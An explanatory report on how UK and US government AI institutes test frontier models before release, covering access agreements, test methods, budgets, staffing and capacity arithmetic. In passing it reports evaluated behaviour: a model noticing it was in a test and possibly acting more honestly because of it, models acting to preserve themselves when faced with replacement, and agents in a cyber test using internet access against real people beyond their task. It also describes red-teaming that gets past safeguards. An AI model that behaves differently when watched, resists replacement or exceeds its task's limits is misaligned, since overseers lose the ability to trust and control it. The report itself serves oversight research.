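# How small government AI institutes test many frontier models before release

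## What the institutes are and how they get to test unreleased models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, usually a large language model that a private company has trained at great expense. Several governments now employ small technical teams to examine such models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Where they can, these teams test a model before its developer releases it to the public, which is called pre-deployment testing. The first such team was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in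 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### Founding, new names and narrower remits

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that ministers made permanent at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, gives their reasons. Companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers' safety research followed no common standard. Tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute's mission was to "minimise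 surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

That national security argument has since displaced much of the rest. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute and announced a team on criminal misuse. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was largely true of its core work, since cyber and biological misuse had been on its list from the start. But the founding paper had also promised tests for biased outputs and effects on democracy, and the new remit left little room for those. In July 2026 the government broke up the science and technology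 department that had housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

The US institute was created after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He also told it to assess adversaries' AI systems and compare them with American ones.

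The third name followed an executive order of September 29, 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST's page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence now lists almost word for word the same duties as in June 2025. In November 2026, however, an Associated Press report described a center that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). Two former officials told the reporter that the center's staff now also answered informally to an office of the White House.

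### Access by agreement

The institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to share it. The model is on the developer's servers, and no British or American law requires the developer to give either institute access.

In the UK the arrangement dates from the Bletchley summit, where leading companies agreed that the institute could test new models before launch. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the public would no longer have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". The deal was voluntary, and Sunak thought binding requirements would probably have to follow, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*. Three years later there were still no binding requirements. AISI has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and only new legislation could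 give it one.

The American agreements are more formal, though no more binding. On August 29, 2024, the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of the GPT and Claude models. Each memorandum set out a framework for access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which also mentions plans to give the companies feedback on safety in collaboration with the British institute. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

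The second gap has narrowed. On May 5, 2026, the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and both partnerships were continuing, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, that specialists from other parts of government can take part, and that some of the work can be done in classified settings. A company that only wanted a certificate for publicity would have little reason to offer this much, so the voluntary system can yield serious access when the developer cooperates.

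A parallel American scheme appeared a month later. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before they go to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order concerns cyber abilities and does not require licensing or clearance. The US institute does not run the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this concentration of authority for its lack of outside validation. In early August a White House official said that the details of the tests were final but did not explain how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House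 official says*). The safety accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Some members of Congress want to give testing a firmer legal basis. One bill would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a testing center within NIST by statute. At present, a president or commerce secretary can rename the institute or redirect it at will.

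Because the institutes lack legal power, they have no formal remedy if a developer declines to take part or offers a model too late for much testing. They can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the developer's wishes. In autumn 2026, AISI lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from it. Institutes need no agreement to test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The US institute, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Without an agreement, though, an institute can test such a model only once it is public, which is too late for a warning to change the release.

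### What the institutes test

Four subjects recur in the institutes' work.

- **Cyber abilities.** Testers measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
- **Chemistry and biology.** The question here is whether a model could help someone make a weapon, for instance by giving instructions or by working out why an experiment had failed.
- **Autonomy and AI development.** Testers look at whether a model can carry out long tasks without supervision, copy itself or resist human intervention, and whether it can help to build more powerful AI.
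- **Safeguards.** These are the measures, such as trained refusals, that should stop a model from giving dangerous help. Testers try to get around them.

Cyber and biology tests measure what a model can do, so testers prefer to run them with the model's safeguards off, because refusals hide its abilities. Tests of the safeguards themselves need them on, in the form the public will encounter. The two kinds of results should be considered together because a dangerous ability poses a different problem when the safeguards are strong than when they are weak.

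*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2024, describes how the institute chooses and designs its tests. Staff begin with a path to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and ask which abilities an attacker would need. Testing the harmful act itself would often be dangerous, so they build a harmless substitute and check with specialists that success on it is evidence of ability to do the real thing. They also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor result in one area doesn't mean the model is weak in the others. This is why coverage, meaning how many of the relevant risks and skills a test touches, matters so much to a team with little time.

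### Automated suites and expert sessions

The institutes do most of their testing through automated suites and expert sessions. An automated suite is a fixed set of tasks that software gives to a model and scores. In an expert session, a specialist works with or against the model by hand.

AISI makes extensive use of "capture the flag" challenges, a common type of automated task. Its staff hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers place it inside a scaffold, a program that supplies tools and prompts and helps the model recover from errors. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the target and returns the output, and the model decides on its next step. A model that uses software tools in steps like this is called an agent. The run ends when the model submits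 the flag or reaches a limit, and software can score it just by comparing the submitted text with the flag. Once the task exists, a team can run it hundreds of times on every new model. Most of the resources go into computing and preparing the task.

In an expert session, a specialist in financial crime might play a fraudster, asking for help with each step of a planned scheme, following up on vague answers, and rephrasing whatever the model refuses. AISI calls this scenario-based probing. Its staff also use a looser form, which starts from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and explores how far the model can get. A specialist can notice and pursue a half-right answer or a strange line of reasoning, which a fixed task doesn't allow. But the method takes up skilled people's time. AISI acknowledged that its expert sessions usually covered fewer areas than its automated tests and that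 it generally tried each scenario only once, so a single lucky or unlucky conversation can skew the finding.

Expert sessions tend to test models in more depth but cover less. Depth means how close a test comes to finding the most a model can do, or the weakest point of its safeguards. It depends heavily on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the model shows its full ability. The same model may fail a hacking task with a poor scaffold and solve it with a better one. Testers can also give the model extra training on similar problems, if the developer allows it. In 2024 AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might, and it warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated results alone.

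### What a test is for

A model's success on a test is good evidence that it has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the tester may have missed the right prompt or run out of time. AISI therefore judged in 2024 that the science was too immature for an outside test to certify a system as safe. When the UK government founded the institute, it had already written that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

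The results have more modest uses. A developer that learns of a specific attack on its safeguards can repair them before launch. Ministers and security agencies learn early what new models can do, so they can prepare. Outside tests also check companies' claims about their own products, but the public benefits only when someone publishes the findings. The US institute recently stopped publishing reports, and members of Congress have asked why.

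The ABC News report contrasts the AI institutes with American car safety regulators, who crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Neither institute can set national standards. Their pre-deployment tests do not license a release, so a developer can launch a model whatever the testers find, unless another authority intervenes. A government may still use other powers to act on what it learns. For example, the Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

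## How many people test how many models

Once a developer has agreed to share a model, an institute needs people who are free to test it. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and the US institute probably has a few dozen people in all. Both try to keep up with several companies at once, and the same staff also build the tests, do research and brief the rest of government.

### Staff and budgets

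The British team grew fast. In June 2023 the UK's science department, DSIT, had a single AI researcher, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the AI Security Institute (AISI). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. DSIT (2026), which housed AISI until this summer, reported in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The department's research budget for the four years from April 2026 included £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year.

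The US institute has much less money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The think tank IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get a total of about $15 million for 2026.

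Press comparisons of the two institutes differ because some reporters leave out the loan. ABC News counted only the $10 million and put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which counts the loan, says AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. NIST has 93 posts across all its AI work, only some of them at the US institute. If AISI has few support staff beyond its 100 or so technical people, the US institute has roughly 40 people or fewer by Transformer's ratio.

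Several proposals would increase the institute's budget. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration requested $27 million for the institute, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. This was the only program increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by NIST officials Gates and Szakal, puts the increase at $17 million, for a total of $28 million. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

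IFP listed the tasks that the administration had given the institute, estimated the people and computing each would need, and checked the results against similar organizations. It concluded that basic tests of new American and foreign models for the gravest risks would cost $26 million a year, and the full list of tasks $84 million. IFP is arguing for more money, and its totals depend on its own staffing assumptions, but the higher figure is close to what AISI already gets. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That comparison is weak, because a model costs no more to test in a large country than in a small one.

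### What the published counts measure

*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. By December 2025 the total had passed 30, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). DSIT also wrote "more than 30" in July 2026, so it is hard to know how many models AISI has tested since the 2025 review.

If AISI had tested close to 30 models by December 2025, it tested about 15 a year in its first two years. Its technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and the 2025–26 annual report. The number of models tested per year may also have risen, since "more than 30" is only a minimum and Beaumont wrote that AISI had tested more systems than ever before, but it is unlikely to have tripled. Much of the new capacity seems to have gone into deeper tests and research. Beaumont's list for 2025 includes a set of tests for early signs that a model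 can copy itself, methods for detecting models that hide their abilities, and a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants.

In May 2026 NIST announced that the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. The total includes tests done both before and after release. It averages about two evaluations a month since August 2024, when the institute signed its first agreements with developers.

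One model might go through several evaluations. A team might test its cyber and biology abilities separately, or test an early version and then the final one. Forty evaluations could therefore cover 40 models or 15, so the two counts cannot be compared directly. They don't show that the American team, with a third of the staff, tests more models than the British one.

Published reports are a third way to count the work, and there are far fewer of them. NIST expected the US institute to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 on its existing budget, or eight with the increase. From 2029 it expected five a year without the extra money and 12 with it. Even 12 a year is well below the recent pace of evaluations, so most of the work would remain unpublished. According to Transformer, the administration halted publication in June 2026. If the halt continues, the institute will miss these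 targets however many models its staff test.

### How many models arrive

The number of new models in a year depends on what counts as new. Developers release small and large versions, minor updates, and sometimes the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic, for example, covered two models, Mythos and Fable, in a single system card (the document in which a developer describes its own safety tests), so counting system cards would give one model instead of two.

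A sensible rule for planning is to count each new top model from a developer and leave out smaller versions and changes that affect only price or speed. A model that differs only in its safeguards needs a new safeguards test, but the team can reuse earlier results on abilities. Under this rule, OpenAI alone released at least two models in 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, within months of each other. Five companies now have testing agreements with the US institute. If each released four such models a year, the institute would have 20 to test, not counting Chinese models. The four is an assumption, and the calculation below uses it only as an example.

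### Calculating the load

Whether a team can keep up depends on three quantities:

load = (models per year × team-weeks per model) ÷ team-weeks available

A team-week is one team working for one week. If the load is above 1, work arrives faster than the teams can do it, and the backlog grows. If it is below 1, the teams have enough time for the work on average over the year.

Take an imaginary institute, with these assumptions:

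- It receives 20 models a year.
- It has four teams, one each for cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and safeguards.
- Each team spends two weeks on every model, so a model takes eight team-weeks.
- Each team can test for 44 weeks a year, which gives 176 team-weeks.

The load is (20 × 8) ÷ 176, or 0.91, so the institute can barely keep up, and only if its teams do nothing but test new models. They also have to build the tests. IFP's $84 million plan allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field. If the four teams spent half their time building tests, 88 team-weeks would remain for testing and the load would double to 1.82. The institute would then have to test fewer models, spend less time on each, or hire more people.

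One team can also be overloaded even when the institute's average load is below 1, because biologists with time to spare can't take over the hacking tests. Suppose cyber tests take three weeks per model and the other three teams share the remaining five weeks. The institute's overall load is still 0.91, but the cyber team has 60 weeks of work a year and 44 weeks to do it in, a load of 1.36.

A separate problem is that models arrive at uneven intervals. Suppose four developers each send a model in the same week. Each team then has eight weeks of work, and the last model waits six weeks for testing to start. If all four are due for release after two weeks, each team can spend only half a week on each model, a quarter of the planned time. Quiet weeks earlier in the year don't help much, because teams can't start testing models that haven't been built.

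Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the usual delay. If models arrive at random and each test takes the same time, then:

average wait = length of test × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

For the imaginary institute, with all four teams testing each model at the same time, the results are as follows.

| Weeks each team spends on a model | Load | Average wait before testing starts |
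|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 weeks |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 1.6 weeks |
| 2 | 0.91 | 10 weeks |
| 2.5 | 1.14 | keeps growing |

If each test takes two weeks, the institute has enough capacity on paper, but the average model waits ten weeks. Cutting tests to one week reduces the average wait to about two working days. Waits will be longer if companies time their launches to compete with one another, because releases will then cluster more than random arrivals do. A pre-deployment test can't be delayed ten weeks if the developer plans to release the model sooner, so a busy institute will usually shorten the test. An institute that wants to test in depth therefore needs teams with free time in an ordinary month, which can look wasteful in a budget.

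The time a test takes also varies. A team at AISI got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Testing has no natural stopping point when a team hasn't found a way past the safeguards.

The supply of team-weeks can also fall without warning. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and several of its teams worked on security instead. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that most testing could resume only around the start of October. New models keep arriving during such a pause. In the worked example, six weeks without cyber tests would leave that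 team about five and a half weeks of work behind. The team has only four spare weeks a year, so it would need more than a year to catch up.

IFP's plan budgets only 8 percent as much for computing as for staff and overheads. In NIST's request, by contrast, pay and benefits take up less than a third of the $16 million increase, and most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment, communications and other services. Both documents are plans, so neither shows how much computing a year of testing uses in practice.

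### Who is hardest to hire

The institutes most need people with two kinds of knowledge. A cyber tester must know how to break into systems and how to get a language model to do it. A biology tester must judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Evaluation engineers, who build the tests and the software that runs them, need experience with frontier models, and many people with that experience work for the companies that make the models. Paul Christiano, the US institute's head of AI safety, previously worked at OpenAI.

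Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that government recruiting is hard, and harder still for testing experts, who can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organization that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty". Short postings may attract people who would not accept a government salary for a whole career, but the institute must then keep replacing staff who know its tests.

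NIST's request lists 34 new posts, including five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior cyber offense specialists. These jobs would pay $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade. IFP thought the institute would have to offer more. It assumed a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and argued that senior researchers would need special pay arrangements above that. With benefits and overheads, IFP estimated that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the institute's entire $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 specialists.

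Hiring staff with new money also takes time. NIST estimated that its 34 posts would provide only 25 full-time workers' worth of labor in 2027, after subtracting a quarter for vacancies. The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" that the institute could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

Citizenship rules further limit whom the American institute can hire. It employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Some of its testing takes place in classified settings, where new employees can't start until the government has cleared them. The wait affects cyber and biology specialists most, since their subjects overlap most with secret work. Other agencies can supply some of the missing expertise. IFP expected the institute to develop its chemical,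 biological and nuclear tests with the energy and homeland security departments, which would reduce the number of specialists it had to hire.

AISI also pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has been good at bringing technical talent into government. It can recruit abroad. Xander Davies, who leads the team that got past ChatGPT's safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. AISI offers recruits large computing resources and priority access to the best models, and describes itself as a startup within government. Its appeal depends partly on developers' goodwill, because it would have less to offer recruits if it lost early access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff by taking on jobs such as funding research or deploying AI in public services.

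The US institute makes a similar offer, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, and his successor resigned within months. Other staff have also left. At the end of September 2026 the institute's careers page listed six teams, including cyber, chemistry and biology, and frontier assessment, and none was hiring.

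## How long and how fully institutes see a model before release

A team with available staff still has to fit its work into the access window, the period between its first access to a model and the model's release. The developer decides how long that window is, which version of the model the testers receive, how much of the model's workings they can see, and what they learn about its training.

### Known access windows

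Companies and institutes rarely publish how long a test lasted, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a starting date. AISI got access on September 22, 2025, and Anthropic released the model before the month ended, so AISI had at most eight days with it before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the length as "less than a week" in one place and one week in another.

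The table lists this and other cases from 2025 and 2026. "Unknown" marks details that do not appear to be public. A snapshot is the model as it stood at one point in its training.

| Model | Tester | Time before release | What the developer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | About 1 week | A late snapshot |
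| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | AISI | Unknown | The model, for cyber tests |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | Unknown | The unreleased model |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | None | Nothing before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | None | Access after release |

The entry for Mythos 5.1 is based on a Financial Times story, summarized in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first major model that a developer withheld from AISI before launch, although comparable American organizations got access. Anthropic did not explain the decision at the time, but the White House asked companies that autumn to let US testers go first. AISI is larger than its US counterpart, so American tests may not fully replace British ones.

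AISI's week with Sonnet 4.5 gives some idea of what an institute can do in a short time. AISI put the model in invented situations, some of which involved its replacement by another model, and compared its behavior with that of older models. Sonnet 4.5 remarked unprompted 16.6 percent of the time that it was in a test, against 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4. It also acted to preserve itself about half as often. AISI relied partly on a test tool and a scenario that Anthropic had already built. It called the work preliminary and had taken only "initial steps" to check whether details of the scenarios had caused the results.

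### Official minimums and maximums

The European Union comes closest to setting a minimum testing period. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires signatories to give testers enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyze the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most test methods and serious risks. The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators.

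Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a requirement, but the wording is looser, and a developer could argue that a routine test needs less time. Developers can also skip outside evaluation if they search for qualified evaluators and find none, or if a new model is about as safe as an earlier one. The safety exemption should rarely apply to the models that institutes most want to test, because a model that clearly outscores its predecessors on dangerous abilities doesn't qualify. The outside evaluator could also be a private firm rather than a government institute.

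Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offers three days still complies. The European figure of 20 business days is about as long, but it is a suggested minimum. A draft of the order from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), trusted partners receive a model before the public does, so the public may get it long after the 30 days end.

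By September 10 the White House had not published the framework for these reviews, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it would limit employees' access to the models, keep the models in high-security environments and require detailed logs. If officials set up these precautions only after the 30 days begin, they will have less time for testing.

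The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 doesn't appear to set any access period. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: monitoring within the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the company's controls work, and a committee of the board. None of these gives a government institute access to a model before release.

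### What testers can do with the model

How much a team learns in a given number of days depends on its kind of access to the model. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal values or train it further. White-box access lets them inspect and change its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these kinds of access with information and time.

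| Level | What testers can do | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts, read answers and reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch filters off | Mostly basic | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also train the model on their own data and see how probable it rated each word | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
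| 3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal values | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

AISI's week with Sonnet 4.5 was too short even for the lowest level. The paper's time frames range from no access before release to more than 20 business days, with less than a week in between. The longest time frame is a proposal. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside testers more than 20 business days, and no outside tester that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They used only public information, so some institutes may have better private arrangements.

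Refusals hide what a model can do, so testers depend on the developer for a version that doesn't refuse. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5, which has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted.

Testers also benefit from seeing the model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which can reveal whether a model failed at a task or chose not to do it. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tested Sonnet 4.5 at the same time as AISI, found that the model never used strategic deception in its tests. But the model's reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and in some cases the model was more likely to behave honestly when it did. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the model's suspicion partly explained the good result, which would have looked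 more reassuring to testers who saw only the answers.

Rate limits, which cap how much text a model will process per minute, can stretch a one-day job to a week. Suppose an automated suite has 200 tasks, the team runs each one ten times, and each run uses 500,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). The suite then needs a billion tokens, which takes about 17 hours at a limit of one million tokens a minute and almost seven days at 100,000. The developer can prevent this delay by raising the limit, but that takes computing power it could use for other work.

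Information from the developer can save time too. If a company reveals which dangerous topics it removed from the training data, testers can choose their questions accordingly. For safeguards tests, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and the US institute details of how their filters work and of weaknesses they already knew about. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such information can partly make up for a short testing window, but warn that testers with little time may be unable to use it. A team with a week can use a short list of known weaknesses on the first day, but can't do much with hundreds of pages of internal results.

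### When the model changes during the test

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, so testers may receive a snapshot that differs from the final version. That snapshot may have faults that the developer later fixes, as the test version of OpenAI's o1 did in 2024. Abilities can also vary between snapshots. When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, some did better on chemical, biological and nuclear tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic took the best score from any snapshot as a cautious estimate, which an institute with only one snapshot can't do.

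A late change to a model or its safeguards can force a team to run its tests again. Further training may have added an ability, or fixed a fault that kept an existing ability hidden. Changes to safeguards are even harder to ignore, because a new filter may block an attack that worked in earlier tests or let through one that failed.

A quick spot check on the new version will catch only large changes. Suppose each version solves about half of the tasks and the team runs each one 100 times. The margin of error on the difference between them, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is:

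1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.14

A real change of less than about 14 percentage points could therefore be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 runs per version, the margin falls to about 4 points, but doing that many runs means more or less repeating the whole test.

Anthropic compared the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot with the released model and found no significant differences in the areas AISI had studied. This made a rerun less urgent, although AISI had to rely on Anthropic's own comparison.

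A longer testing window increases the risk that an institute tests a model quite different from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a lot in the 20 business days before release. US officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible, which avoids most reruns but leaves less time for the tests. A developer could solve this by finishing the model a month before launch and leaving it unchanged, but few companies will want to hold back a finished product for that long.

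### A ten-day window, day by day

The hypothetical calendar below uses the imaginary institute from the previous section, whose four teams each spend two weeks on a model. It assumes that all four teams are free, that their tests already exist, and that the developer supplies versions with and without safeguards and sets a generous rate limit.

| Working day | Automated tests | Expert work |
|---|---|---|
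| 1 | Connect the model and run a few trial tasks | Read the developer's notes and agree on priorities |
| 2 | Adapt the scaffold to the model and start the full suites | Start attacking the safeguards |
| 3–4 | Finish the full suites | Hold biology and cyber sessions with the safeguards off |
| 5 | Read the failed runs to find software faults and refusals | Tell the engineers which abilities look stronger than expected |
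| 6–7 | Rerun the hardest tasks with better prompts and tools | Follow up the most worrying leads |
| 8 | Compare the scores with those of older models | Check that successful attacks work repeatedly |
| 9 | Write up the results | Write up the results |
| 10 | Send the results to the developer | Explain the findings to the developer and brief ministers |

The teams spend about seven of the ten days testing, and only two of those on elicitation. This leaves no time for several useful kinds of work. If an expert finds an unexpected ability on day 4, nobody has time to build and check a new automated test for it. The institute can't run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model, because it would have to recruit and train participants. Training the model further on the testers' own data would also take too long. If the developer fixes a weakness in its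 safeguards after day 10, the institute can't test the fix before launch.

If the developer sent a new version on the morning of day 7, the teams could either repeat the full suites on days 7 and 8, losing half their elicitation time and the comparison with older models, or finish the planned work and warn readers that the results apply to an earlier version. If the window were only five days, the teams would have to drop the second round of tests and publish the first-round results.

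More staff would help with some of this. A second cyber team could follow up twice as many leads in the same week. But even a large team has to wait for long automated runs to finish and can't correct faults in a test until it has seen the first results.

### The argument over short windows

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers need weeks with a model but get only days. In their view, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. By this standard, even the ten-day calendar allows only shallow testing, which risks a false negative, where the testers miss a dangerous ability that the model has.

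The general point is convincing, but the three-week threshold is a judgment. The paper draws on earlier research, published evaluation reports and conversations with experts, but it doesn't measure how many abilities testers miss after one, three or ten weeks. An institute could measure this by testing a model for a week, continuing for two months after release, and counting the abilities it missed in the first week.

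Institutes can also find serious risks quickly, as AISI did with ChatGPT's safeguards, especially when they have the right test ready. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI had been building increasingly hard cyber tests since 2023, so it had done most of the work before the model arrived. In a short window, institutes are most likely to miss abilities that they have no test for yet or that appear only after careful elicitation.

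Developers have three main reasons to keep testing windows short. The first is the release schedule, because a finished model earns nothing while it waits and a competitor may launch before it. WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) suggests that a review longer than 30 days might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. The second is secrecy, because testers with deep access might work out details of the model's design, and those who deal with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Third, someone at the company has to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

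The need for secrecy justifies tight access controls more than it justifies short testing windows. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, logs and accounts that expire automatically, and testers can use a model without its parameters leaving the developer's servers. A dedicated contact person would ease the burden on staff. The release schedule is a harder problem, because testing the final version for longer requires either launching later or ending training earlier.

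### Testing before and after the window

An institute can gain time by starting tests while the model is still in development. Charnock and colleagues include snapshots from different points in training even at their lowest access level. Testers can use an early snapshot to adapt their scaffold, find faults in their tests and see which abilities are growing fastest. They can then skip most of the first two days of the calendar when the final version arrives. But results from an early snapshot don't count as results for the final model, and the developer has to reveal its plans months ahead.

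Testing can also continue after release, when the version is final and testers no longer face a launch deadline. Under the EU code, developers are expected to monitor their models on the market, and Charnock and colleagues read it as giving outside evaluators access to versions with the fewest safeguards for this purpose. Without that access, testers have to use the commercial product, with its filters and rate limits. Access can be slow to arrange even after release. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks. Warnings also come late at this stage, although the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model.

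One compromise is to release a model in stages. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, so fewer people could misuse it than if it had been open to everyone. If a developer gives an institute access during that limited stage, its testers get more time with a nearly final model, and their findings can still affect the wider release.

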